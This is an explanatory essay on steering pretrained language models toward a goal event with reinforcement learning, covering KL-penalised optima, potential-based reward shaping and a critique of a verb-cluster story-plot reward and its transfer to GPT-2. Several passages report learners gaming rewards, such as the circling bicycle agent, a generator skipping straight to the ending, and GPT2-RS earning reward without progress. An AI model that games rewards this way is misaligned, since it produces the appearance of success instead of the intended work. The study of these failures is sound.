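# Steering pretrained language models to a chosen endpoint with reinforcement learning, and whether the control carries over from small models to large ones

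## How reinforcement learning gives a language model a goal

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. Pretraining on a large body of writing adjusts the network until its probabilities match the way people tend to continue a text. To produce text, a program draws one token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. This can produce fluent prose, but it has no built-in way to reach a chosen event, such as a plot that ends in a marriage or a conversation that ends in a donation.

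Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. It can make a language model more likely to write texts that reach the chosen event. The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to write many complete texts during training, and larger models need more computation for each text. It is therefore easier to develop a technique on small models, but this leaves open whether the same control carries over to large ones.

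### Why sampling reaches a chosen event only by chance

Write x for the prompt and y for the text that follows it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor depends only on the tokens before it. The *goal event* is the event that the text is meant to reach, and the *goal rate* is the share of sampled texts that reach it within the allowed length. The goal rate is the sum of π(y | x) over all texts that contain the event, and its size is a by-product of pretraining. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) built a system for generating plots that end in love or marriage. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, they note that plain sampling offers no guarantee of reaching such an ending "except by coincidence".

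The longer a text is, the more likely it is to contain a given event by chance. Suppose each sentence of a fifteen-sentence story has a 1.2% chance of containing a wedding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wedding is then 1 − 0.988¹⁵, or about 17%.

One remedy that needs no training is to sample stories until one contains a wedding. This takes six drafts on average at a goal rate of 17%, and a million at a rate of one in a million. Best-of-N selection fixes the number of drafts in advance by sampling N candidates and keeping the one that scores best. Neither method is much use for a whole conversation with a person, who will remember the failed attempts. A request in the prompt changes x and may raise the goal rate a great deal if the model follows instructions well, but the model still commits to its output one token at a time.

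### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

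Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe the formulation in which every token is an action. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the transition appends the new token. The reward is zero until the end-of-text token, when the whole text receives its score. In the goal-reaching case, that score is 1 if the goal event occurred and 0 otherwise, which makes it a *sparse reward*. A pretrained model is already a policy because it outputs a probability for every action in every state (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), so training only has to adjust its weights. The same guide puts the number of possible actions per step at 32,000 to 128,000, the usual range of vocabulary sizes.

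Designers can also choose larger actions. In *TDRM* (2025), a method for scoring partial chains of reasoning, each action is a new sentence, and in the story system of Tambwekar and colleagues it is the next plot event. For dialogue, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, define the state as the conversation so far and the action as a private thought about strategy followed by an utterance. The other party's reply is then part of the transition, so the same action can lead to different states. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that if a complete reply counts as one action, a task with a single reply becomes a one-step decision, while a conversation of several turns remains a multi-step decision process.

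When a system chooses whole sentences instead of single tokens, it is easier to tell which choice led to the wedding at the end. A story of fifteen sentences, each twenty tokens long, contains 300 token decisions but only fifteen sentence decisions. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. No algorithm can compare them all, so a system that chooses whole sentences needs a language model to propose a few candidates first.

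The value V(s) is the expected future reward from following the policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting, both are probabilities of reaching the goal.

### REINFORCE, PPO and Q-learning

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest way to train a policy directly. The model writes a complete text, known as a *rollout*, the reward function scores it, and the weights θ move by

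θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

where α is the step size, R the reward and b a baseline. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled text more likely, so a text that scores above the baseline becomes more probable and one that scores below it becomes less so. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the expected value of ∇ log π is zero, but a good one makes the updates much less noisy. A common choice is the mean reward of a group of texts from the same prompt. If three of sixteen stories reach the wedding, the mean is about 0.19. The three successes then carry a weight of 0.81 and the thirteen failures a weight of −0.19.

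Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017, limits how much the policy can gain from a change made on the strength of one batch of samples. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the current weights divided by its probability when the batch was drawn, and let A be the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. PPO maximises the average of

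min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. But the clip only limits changes within each batch, and many small changes can still move the policy far from where it started. Language model training therefore commonly adds a *KL penalty*, which measures the policy's distance from the *reference model*, the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the penalty is equivalent to changing the reward for a text y from r(y) to r(y) − β · (log π(y) − log π₀(y)), where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a text becomes e² (about 7.4) times as probable as it was under the reference model, its reward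 falls by 2β.

Q-learning takes another route and learns the Q-function first. After each step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the update in Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. Suppose that the current estimate for a move in a conversation is 0.2 and that the best reply available afterwards has an estimate of 0.5. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the estimate for the move rises to 0.23. Over many steps, knowledge of the goal spreads backwards from the end of the conversation to its opening. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. Since the update needs only records of states, actions and rewards, it can learn from old conversations that some other system or person conducted. The resulting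 estimator can also be quite separate from the language model whose actions it rates, which matters a good deal when the language model is too large to train.

### What training with a KL penalty aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows how high a goal rate a given β allows. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

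with both sums over all possible texts. Now define a candidate solution,

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π⋆(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z. If this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and what remains is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π⋆(y) )

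The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of π from π⋆, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π⋆ are the same. The best policy is therefore π⋆, which gives each text its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

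For a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere the solution becomes very simple. Let p be the goal rate of the reference model. Texts that reach the goal have total probability p and a multiplier of exp(1/β). All others have total probability 1 − p and a multiplier of 1. Hence Z = 1 − p + p · exp(1/β), which is also what the derivation for binary rewards in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives when success means success at the first attempt. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same expression for any two reward values. The new goal rate p⋆ satisfies

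p⋆ / (1 − p⋆) = ( p / (1 − p) ) · exp(1/β)

so the log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β.

A reference goal rate of 17% corresponds to odds of 0.17/0.83, or 0.205. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², about 7.4, which gives odds of 1.51 and a goal rate of about 60%. At β = 0.25 the multiplier is e⁴, about 54.6, which gives odds of 11.2 and a goal rate of about 92%. With the same penalty β, the goal rate rises by far fewer percentage points if the goal is much rarer in the reference model.

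| β | Factor on the odds | From 17% | From 1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 36% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 60% | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 92% | 36% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.2% |

Ideal training multiplies the probability of every text that reaches the goal by the same factor, so the relative probabilities of those texts don't change. If one wedding story was twice as likely as another under the reference model, it is still twice as likely after training. This is why a KL penalty can raise the goal rate without, in principle, making the prose worse.

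As β approaches 0, the multiplier on successful texts grows without limit, and the share of failures shrinks to zero. The limiting distribution is the reference model conditioned on success, which assigns probability π₀(y)/p to each text that reaches the goal and zero to the rest. Drawing drafts from the reference model and discarding the failures produces exactly the same distribution. Training in this limit only moves the computation spent on discarded drafts to an earlier stage, so that afterwards the first draft succeeds. If p = 0, the probability of success stays at 0 for every β.

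*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting β to exactly 0, unlike letting it approach 0, gives the objective of plain REINFORCE, which makes no reference to the base model. Every policy that always succeeds is then equally good, including one that repeats a single wedding story for ever. Korbak and colleagues call this outcome distribution collapse and list story generation among the tasks where researchers have seen the accompanying loss of fluency and variety.

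The formula describes the optimal distribution, and a real training run may stop well short of it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems at β = 0.1, with a correct answer as the goal. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. For a single question with a base rate of 21%, the formula gives more than 99.9%. Mroueh's algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of samples, but this raises the exponent to about 2/β or more, so it does not explain the gap. The gap arises partly because 21% is an average over questions, and the success rate hardly moved on those with a base rate of zero, as the theory predicts. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical error.

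The formula does not include the number of parameters. If a larger model responds differently to the same reward and β, the difference must come from its starting goal rate or how closely training approaches the optimum.

### Sparse rewards and how to shape them

Rare events cause trouble in the second of these. At β = 0.1 the ideal policy raises a goal rate of 1% to 99.6%, but the learner can find that policy only through texts that reach the goal. With groups of sixteen samples and the group mean as the baseline, the policy gradient is zero if all sixteen fail, because every reward equals the mean. This happens in 5% of groups when the goal rate is 17%, in 85% when it is 1%, and in more than 98% when it is 0.1%. Wiewiora notes that, in general, the learner in tasks of this kind must reach a goal state at least once before it can find the best policy, and that with badly chosen starting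 estimates the search can take time exponential in the number of states and actions.

Even when a story succeeds, the reward doesn't identify which parts made it succeed. REINFORCE applies the same weight to all 300 tokens, whether they belong to the engagement scene or to an idle remark about the weather. The difference in how much they contribute to success emerges only over many rollouts.

*Reward shaping* adds rewards for steps toward the goal, or replaces the original reward with them. A well-known danger is that the learner collects these rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target, rewarding it for riding toward the target but not punishing it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give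 a numerical example. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. Going back and forth therefore earns 1 per round trip, and with no discounting, a cyclist who never stops will collect more than the goal is worth. In text, a bonus for each scene in which the lovers meet would favour a story where they keep meeting and never marry.

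Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Assign to every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The terms cancel along a path. With γ = 1, a path of three steps collects [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)], which equals Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In this undiscounted case the final state must have potential zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever happened in between. With a smaller γ, the intermediate terms still cancel because later steps are discounted. In the bicycle example, a step forward now receives a bonus of 3 and a step back a penalty of 3, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus and penalty.

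The best policy therefore stays the same. The optimal Q-values of the shaped problem equal the original ones minus Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from every action in a state doesn't change which action ranks first. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best unless one assumes more about the decision process. The result extends to training with a KL penalty. If shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every complete text, the constant cancels between exp(r/β) and Z, so π⋆ does not change.

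Suppose the goal is a story in which two characters marry, and the potential is 0 at the opening, 0.3 once they have met and 0.6 once they are engaged. The learner receives a reward of 0.3 for the meeting and another 0.3 for the engagement. If the couple then part for good, the potential returns to 0 and the learner loses the 0.6. If they marry, the story enters its final state, and the learner loses the 0.6 but receives the goal reward of 1. If the story runs out of length while they are still engaged, the learner also loses the 0.6 and ends with nothing. The rewards for partial progress help the learner early on but add nothing to the total reward for a finished story.

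The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but not that a learner will find it quickly. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the optimal value function, because the shaped reward would then show at each step whether the situation had improved or worsened. Someone who already had that function would have little need to train, so designers use an estimate, such as minus the distance to the target in a grid or, for text, a learned estimate of the chance of reaching the goal from the current state. Wiewiora proved that shaping a Q-learner with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to its starting Q-values, so a bad potential can slow learning just as bad starting values can. The theorem does not cover many of the shaped rewards used for text. For example, Tambwekar and colleagues scored each new event by its verb without subtracting the previous event's score.

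### Three ways for control to pass from small models to large ones

The claim "It works on a small model, so it will work on a large one" can mean three different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

*Transfer of the recipe* means using the same training method on a bigger model. For example, the shaped reward that Tambwekar and colleagues devised for a small recurrent network could be used to train GPT-2, a larger pretrained model that OpenAI released in 2019. Only the training procedure carries over. The larger model generates its own rollouts and starts from its own goal rate, so training can fail where it succeeded with the smaller model, for instance because the larger model seldom generates the goal event.

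With *transfer of the controller*, the large model is a *frozen model*, whose weights stay fixed while something else learns to guide it. Hong and colleagues trained a network with only two hidden layers on recorded interactions to estimate how likely a plan is to lead to a given outcome. GPT-4 drafts the plan, receives the estimates for several good and bad outcomes, and revises. The small network does not need to be able to write, but it can only help improve plans that the large model produces. Success with this method does not show whether reinforcement learning on the large model itself would have worked.

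*Transfer of the learned change* uses the difference that reinforcement learning made to a small model as the training signal for a larger one. The formula for π⋆ suggests why this is possible. The logarithm of π⋆(y)/π₀(y) equals r(y)/β minus a constant, so comparing the small model before and after training recovers its reward. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this difference from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to improve one with 7 billion at competition mathematics. The larger model had outscored the smaller one from the start, so copying the smaller model's answers would have made it worse.

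## A small story model trained to end in love or marriage

Tambwekar and colleagues released their story generator as a preprint in 2018 and presented it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2019. Training raised its average goal rate from about 38% to about 94%. This gain depended on restricting the model's choice of verbs as well as on the reward shaping credited in the paper's title. With the same reward but no such restriction, the rate fell to about 20%.

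### Stories as event tuples

The model writes *event tuples* instead of sentences. Each tuple reduces a sentence to a subject, a verb, an object and a modifier, which is any other significant noun, such as an indirect object. The object and the modifier may be empty. Tambwekar and colleagues took this format from Martin and colleagues, who had found in 2018 that a plot generator predicts more accurately when it works with events of this kind than with full sentences.

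Most words in a tuple are categories. WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the specific to the general, supplies the category two levels above each noun. VerbNet, a dictionary that groups verbs with related meanings, supplies the *verb class*. One published tuple has "relative" as its subject, disappearance-48.2 as its verb class and two empty slots. Human translators turned it into "My cousin died." Many different sentences produce the same tuple, so patterns recur often enough for a small network to learn them.

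The stories came from Carnegie Mellon University's collection of film summaries. They varied too much for event patterns to stand out, so Tambwekar and colleagues sorted them by topic into 100 "genres" and kept one that looked like soap opera. They trained on 90% of it and held back 10% for testing.

The language model is an encoder-decoder network in which an encoder reads one event and a decoder writes the next. Both use LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers forward as memory. The list has 1,024 entries, which implies about 4.2 million recurrent weights per layer. The network learned from pairs of consecutive events, so it predicts each event only from the one before, written P(eᵢ₊₁ | eᵢ) in the paper's notation.

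The two goals were the VerbNet verb classes *admire-31.2*, standing for falling in love, and *marry-36.2*, standing for getting married. *Admire-31.2* includes love, adore and cherish, but also hate, despise, fear and mourn. The University of Rochester's VerbNet listing for *marry-36.2* includes hug, kiss, date and divorce. A tuple also has no slot for negation, so "she never loved him" would count as love. In one published nine-event story, the marry class appears halfway through as "They hugged." The story then reaches its goal of falling in love with "They adored the party." The goal rates below count verbs like these, so they are a looser test than whether a reader would find a romance at the end.

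### A reward made from distances between verbs

To avoid a sparse reward, Tambwekar and colleagues used the training stories to score every verb, then rewarded each new event according to its verb's score. Verbs are useful for this because some tend to occur close to the goal. For example, "meet" often comes shortly before characters fall in love, while "leave" is usually further from that point.

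The score has two parts. With v for the verb and g for the goal verb, the nearness part is

r₁(v) = log Σ ( l − d )

where the sum runs over all stories in which v comes before g, l is the number of events in the story and d is the number of events from v to g. The closer the two verbs are, the larger l − d becomes. The frequency part is

r₂(v) = log( k / N )

where N is the number of times v occurs in the corpus and k is the number of times it occurs before the goal verb. It should keep the model away from verbs that seldom lead up to the goal. The reward is the product

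R(v) = α · r₁(v) · r₂(v)

with a normalisation constant α whose value the paper does not give.

Take marriage as the goal and an invented corpus of three stories, with each event reduced to its verb:

- Story 1: leave, travel, help, meet, marry
- Story 2: leave, meet, help, marry
- Story 3: help, meet, leave, help

In the first story, which has five events, "meet" comes one event before the wedding, which gives 5 − 1 = 4. In the second, which has four events, it comes two events before the wedding, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. The third has no wedding and adds nothing. The sum is 6, and its natural logarithm is 1.79. "Meet" occurs three times in the corpus and twice before a wedding, so the frequency part is log(2/3), or −0.41. The values for the other verbs are calculated the same way.

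| Verb | Sum of l − d | r₁ | k/N | r₂ | r₁ · r₂ | r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| meet | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1.79 | 2/3 | −0.41 | −0.73 | 1.39 |
| help | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1.79 | 2/4 | −0.69 | −1.24 | 1.10 |
| travel | 2 | 0.69 | 1/1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| leave | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.69 | 2/3 | −0.41 | −0.28 | 0.29 |

Taken separately, both parts work roughly as intended. "Meet" and "help" score highest for nearness, and "travel", which occurs only before a wedding, scores highest for frequency. Oddly, the nearness part sums over stories instead of averaging, so a common verb can score well even if it usually appears far from the wedding. If ten five-event stories began with "leave" and ended with a wedding, "leave" would have a sum of 10 and overtake "meet".

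### The sign of the printed formula

Multiplying the two parts causes a more serious problem, because the product is zero or negative for every verb that ever precedes the goal. A verb cannot occur before the goal more often than it occurs at all, so k/N is at most 1 and its logarithm is never positive. The nearness part is never negative, because the number of events between a verb and the goal that follows it is always less than the length of the story.

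"Meet" should earn more than "leave", because the two verbs have the same frequency and "meet" is nearer the wedding. With a positive α, however, "meet" earns −0.73 and "leave" earns −0.28. A negative α corrects this order but puts another pair in the wrong order. "Meet" should earn more than "help", because the two are equally near the wedding and "meet" leads up to one more reliably, but "help" earns 1.24 and "meet" earns 0.73. Neither sign makes both parts of the reward work as the paper describes. A verb that never precedes the goal causes a worse problem, because both of its logarithms are log 0 and the product of two negative infinities is positive infinity. Any working program needs a special rule for such verbs.

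Tambwekar and colleagues write only that they normalised the rewards across all the verbs in the corpus. Rescaling the products to run from 0 to 1 would make them positive but leave them in the same wrong order. To correct the ranking in the example, the program could rescale each part to positive numbers before multiplying, or it could add the parts instead. The last column of the table shows the results of adding, with "meet" first and "leave" last.

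No correction seems to have followed. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2019) released their code as *StoryPlot RewardShaping*, with a README that lists the code as unmaintained but has no note about an error in the formula. The conference's page for the paper has no erratum either. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with two of the same authors, reused the reward with GPT-2. It added the brackets around l − d that the original lacks and replaced α with 1 divided by the number of verbs. Because that value is positive, the nearness part still counts the wrong way round.

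This objection applies to the formula as printed. The program that trained the models may have computed something more sensible, and the results suggest that its rewards were at least positive. Under REINFORCE without a baseline, a negative reward makes the chosen event less likely, so a model given negative rewards for every event leading to a wedding would be unlikely to reach one 93% of the time.

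### Why the reward is not potential-based

Correcting the sign would still not bring the reward under the theorem on potential-based shaping. Tambwekar and colleagues update the weights in the direction

R(v(eᵢ₊₁)) · ∇ log P(eᵢ₊₁ | eᵢ)

which contains the score of the new event but does not subtract that of the old one. They also start each update from an event in the corpus and look one event ahead, so whether a complete story ever reached the goal plays no part in it. The verb scores replace the original reward, whereas the theorem is about rewards added to it.

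If "meet" had the highest score of any verb, the best policy would be to write an endless series of meetings, and if the goal verb did, the best policy would be to jump straight to the wedding. According to Alabdulkarim and colleagues, Tambwekar and colleagues had observed the second problem in practice, when a generator rewarded only for closeness to the goal learned to skip to the end of the story.

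### Verb clusters and the restriction on the next verb

To prevent such jumps, Tambwekar and colleagues grouped the verbs into clusters ordered by reward. They used Jenks natural breaks, a method that divides numbers into groups of similar values. During training, if the current event's verb belongs to cluster c, the program allows only verbs from cluster c + 1 in the next event. It samples the subject, object and modifier without restriction.

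If the scores in the last column of the table are used to form three clusters, the lowest contains "leave", the middle one "travel", and the highest "help" and "meet". After an event with "leave", the program has to choose "travel", even if the language model gives it a very low probability. If the reward is positive, the update then makes "travel" more probable after "leave". Repeated over the whole corpus, these updates train the network to move up one cluster at a time.

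This differs from ordinary REINFORCE, which learns from actions the policy itself has sampled. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe the method as teacher forcing, in which the program generates an event and swaps its verb for one known to be closer to the goal. They say the swap can produce unusual combinations of subject, verb and object. The procedure resembles supervised learning on edited examples, where the cluster determines which verb the network learns to produce and the reward sets how strongly it learns it.

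A single update should take a larger step when the language model gave the chosen verb a low probability, although Tambwekar and colleagues expected the opposite. The usual output layer of a language model turns a raw score for each option into a probability p, and this kind of update raises the chosen option's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. The score of a verb with a probability of 1% therefore rises almost twenty times as much as that of a verb with a probability of 95%. This helps explain why the restriction is so effective, since it makes the program use verbs that the model would almost never have chosen, and one update changes the scores of those verbs the most.

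### Goal rates with and without the restriction

Tambwekar and colleagues compared three models. The baseline was the network after 200 passes through the training data, with no reinforcement learning. The other two started from the baseline's weights and trained for another 200 passes with the reward, only one of them with the restriction to the next cluster. Every event in the held-out stories served as the opening of a generated story, which ended when it reached the goal verb, when the model produced an end-of-story token, or after fifteen events.

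| Goal | Model | Goal rate | Perplexity | Average length in events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| admire | Held-out film stories | 20.30% | – | 7.59 |
| admire | Baseline | 35.52% | 48.06 | 7.11 |
| admire | Reward without restriction | 15.82% | 5.73 | 7.32 |
| admire | Reward with restriction | 94.29% | 7.61 | 4.90 |
| marry | Held-out film stories | 24.64% | – | 7.37 |
| marry | Baseline | 39.92% | 48.06 | 6.94 |
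| marry | Reward without restriction | 24.05% | 9.78 | 7.38 |
| marry | Reward with restriction | 93.35% | 7.05 | 5.76 |

Averaged over the two goals, the baseline reached the goal in 37.7% of stories, the restricted model in 93.8% and the unrestricted model in 19.9%. The reward alone therefore roughly halved the goal rate, and adding the restriction raised it by 74 percentage points. Tambwekar and colleagues explain that verbs from the next cluster rarely come up in the unrestricted system, so its reward is often low. They designed the verb scores to replace a sparse reward with a dense one, but it seems that useful rewards stayed rare until the program was made to choose verbs that produced them.

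The ranking of verbs clearly mattered, because the clusters come from it. It worked as a rule about which verb may come next, but there is little evidence that it also worked as a reward. Two further experiments would help separate these roles. The first would keep the restriction but give every permitted verb the same reward of 1. If the goal rate stayed near 94%, the sizes of the rewards would not matter. The second would apply the restriction to the baseline while it generates stories, with no further training. Without these experiments, the safest reading is that the restriction was necessary and that the contribution of the reward beyond the clusters is unknown. Anyone who uses the recipe on a larger model would therefore need to include the restriction along with the reward. The restriction is easy to impose here because the verb has its own slot in the tuple, which it does not have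 in ordinary prose.

The baseline also reached the goals fairly often. If every opening had the baseline's average chance of success and drafts were independent, at least one of six baseline drafts would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.623⁶ = 0.94). Reinforcement learning usefully spares the user the five extra drafts, but the experiment does not show that the method can reach an event the language model almost never produces.

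### Story length and perplexity

A model could achieve a goal rate of 100% by following every opening immediately with a wedding, so the length of the stories also matters. The restricted model reached love after 4.90 events on average and marriage after 5.76, compared with about seven events for the baseline and the film stories. Some shortening is inevitable because a story stops as soon as it reaches the goal. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that the restricted model reaches the goal sooner without jumping there immediately. That is a fair description of the average, but an average of 4.90 could still include quite a few stories that end after two events.

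Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty when predicting text. A perplexity of 48 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely options. After reinforcement learning, perplexity fell from 48.06 to between 5.73 and 9.78, which is surprising because training toward a goal usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward, which they derived from the distribution of verbs in the corpus. But the reinforcement-trained models also had 400 passes through the data, twice as many as the baseline, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of longer training. A baseline trained for 400 passes would have separated them. Lower perplexity also didn't reliably mean better control, since the model with the lowest perplexity in the experiment, 5.73, had the lowest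 goal rate.

### What readers made of the stories

Few people enjoy reading lists of event tuples, so Tambwekar and colleagues had to translate their stories into English before anyone could rate them. Martin and colleagues had built a second neural network for this, but it was not accurate enough. Tambwekar and colleagues instead trained 26 people to translate. Each person worked alone, then agreed on a final version with a partner who had translated the same story. They were told not to add details, change the word order or choose a better verb, even to improve the plot.

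The translators worked on five stories from the restricted model, five from the baseline and three from the held-out films. Tambwekar and colleagues then recruited 175 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and removed 25 for failing to answer the written questions properly. The remaining 150 each read one story of each kind and rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

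Readers found the order of events significantly more plausible in the restricted model's stories than in the baseline's, and they agreed significantly more often that the story followed a single plot (p < 0.05 for both). They also gave the restricted model higher ratings for whether each sentence made sense next to its neighbours, but this difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in overall quality, enjoyment or resemblance to a soap opera. Three of the nine statements, on grammar, repetition and interesting language, are weak measures of the model because people wrote the sentences. Even so, the restricted model's stories scored significantly lower on grammar than the film stories. The trained model and the baseline both left the object and modifier empty more often than the films did, and a verb such as "rob" makes a poor sentence without an object.

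It makes sense that plausible order and a single plot were the qualities that improved, since the clusters teach the model which verbs come before which. But the 150 readers rated only ten generated stories, so the results are precise for those ten and much weaker evidence of how people would rate the next ten. Tambwekar and colleagues caution that five random stories may not represent a model. They also chose only stories of five to ten events. The restricted model's stories about love averaged 4.90 events, so some were too short to qualify, and these were the most likely to have rushed to the ending. The upper limit probably helped the baseline by excluding stories that ran to fifteen events.

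Training on a reward can easily damage qualities the reward ignores, so Tambwekar and colleagues count it as a success that readers did not rate the restricted model significantly below the baseline on any of the nine statements. With only five stories from each model, however, the ratings would have reliably revealed only a large loss of quality. Swapping verbs produces odd phrases, such as "They robbed the pack", and these may be more common than the ratings suggest.

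## The same recipe applied to GPT-2

Alabdulkarim and colleagues applied the 2019 recipe to GPT-2, which writes ordinary sentences and so needs no human translators. They called the trained model GPT2-RS (for reward shaping) and described it as a "near-literal update" of the earlier story generator. Training raised its goal rate from 17% to 42% for one goal and from 19% to 33% for the other, far below the 94% achieved in 2019. They concluded that the earlier techniques "do not transfer to large pre-trained language models". But they had changed much besides the model, including the restriction on verbs that had made the 2019 system work.

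### Why swapping verbs fails in ordinary sentences

The 2019 program could force each verb to come from the next cluster because a tuple's verb slot can hold any verb class, whatever the subject and object. The translators had to make sense of any odd combinations.

GPT-2's sentences have no separate slot for the verb. If GPT-2 writes "Morgan walks into the cavern" and the program needs a verb from the admire class, swapping the verb gives "Morgan admires into the cavern", which isn't English because "into the cavern" was written to follow "walks". To fix this, the program would have to choose a particular verb, put it in the right form and rewrite everything after it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that swapping verbs without such rewriting could produce nonsense and did not improve GPT-2's goal rate. They give no figures for this trial, although it was the closest they came to testing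 the original restriction on GPT-2.

### Twenty candidates instead of a forced verb

They started from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on 1,102 plots from a science fiction corpus, holding back another 472 for testing. The fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, was the baseline. The two goals were *admire-31.2*, which was also used in 2019, and *discover-84*, a class of thirteen verbs that includes find, guess and solve.

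The reward is nearly the same verb score as before. The 2019 version counted a verb only when it came before the goal, but the new one counts every story that contains both, in either order. A verb that usually follows a discovery can therefore score as high as one that leads up to it.

For each training step, the program takes a sentence from the corpus as a query and has GPT-2 write twenty candidates for the next sentence. It cuts each candidate at the first full stop or after twenty tokens, finds the verb and compares its cluster with that of the query's verb:

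- A candidate that stays in the same cluster or moves one cluster forward earns the full verb score.
- A candidate that moves further forward earns the score divided by the number of clusters it moved.
- A candidate that moves backward earns nothing.

For example, if the current cluster is 2, a sentence with a verb in cluster 3 earns its full score, and one with a verb in cluster 5 earns a third of its score. Staying in cluster 2 also earns the full score under these rules, so the model can collect rewards without making progress. This contradicts the paper's list of training steps, in which the program accepts only forward moves and draws a new query if there are none.

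This filter is much weaker than a forced verb. If 5% of GPT-2's sentences after a given query move forward, the chance that at least one of twenty candidates does so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance falls to 18% if only 1% move forward, and to 2% if 0.1% do. The filter therefore skips most queries where forward moves are rare, and GPT2-RS learns mainly from moves that GPT-2 already makes fairly often.

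The program then updates GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty, using a method from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). This method lets the program strengthen the penalty when the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is above a chosen target, and weaken it when the divergence is below the target. The target for GPT2-RS was 6. As in the 2019 paper, each update looks only one step ahead.

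### Goal rates, repetition and perplexity

Each model continued the first sentences of the 472 held-out stories for up to fifteen more sentences.

| Goal | Model | Goal rate | Perplexity | Stories that repeat a four-word sequence | Average length in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admire | Baseline | 16.74% | 39.36 | 36% | 15.01 |
| admire | GPT2-RS | 41.95% | 40.03 | 3% | 8.67 |
| discover | Baseline | 18.86% | 39.36 | 34% | 15.26 |
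| discover | GPT2-RS | 33.47% | 38.95 | 5% | 9.71 |

In their introduction, Alabdulkarim and colleagues give a 50% goal rate for this method. Neither goal reached that rate, and the two averaged 37.7%.

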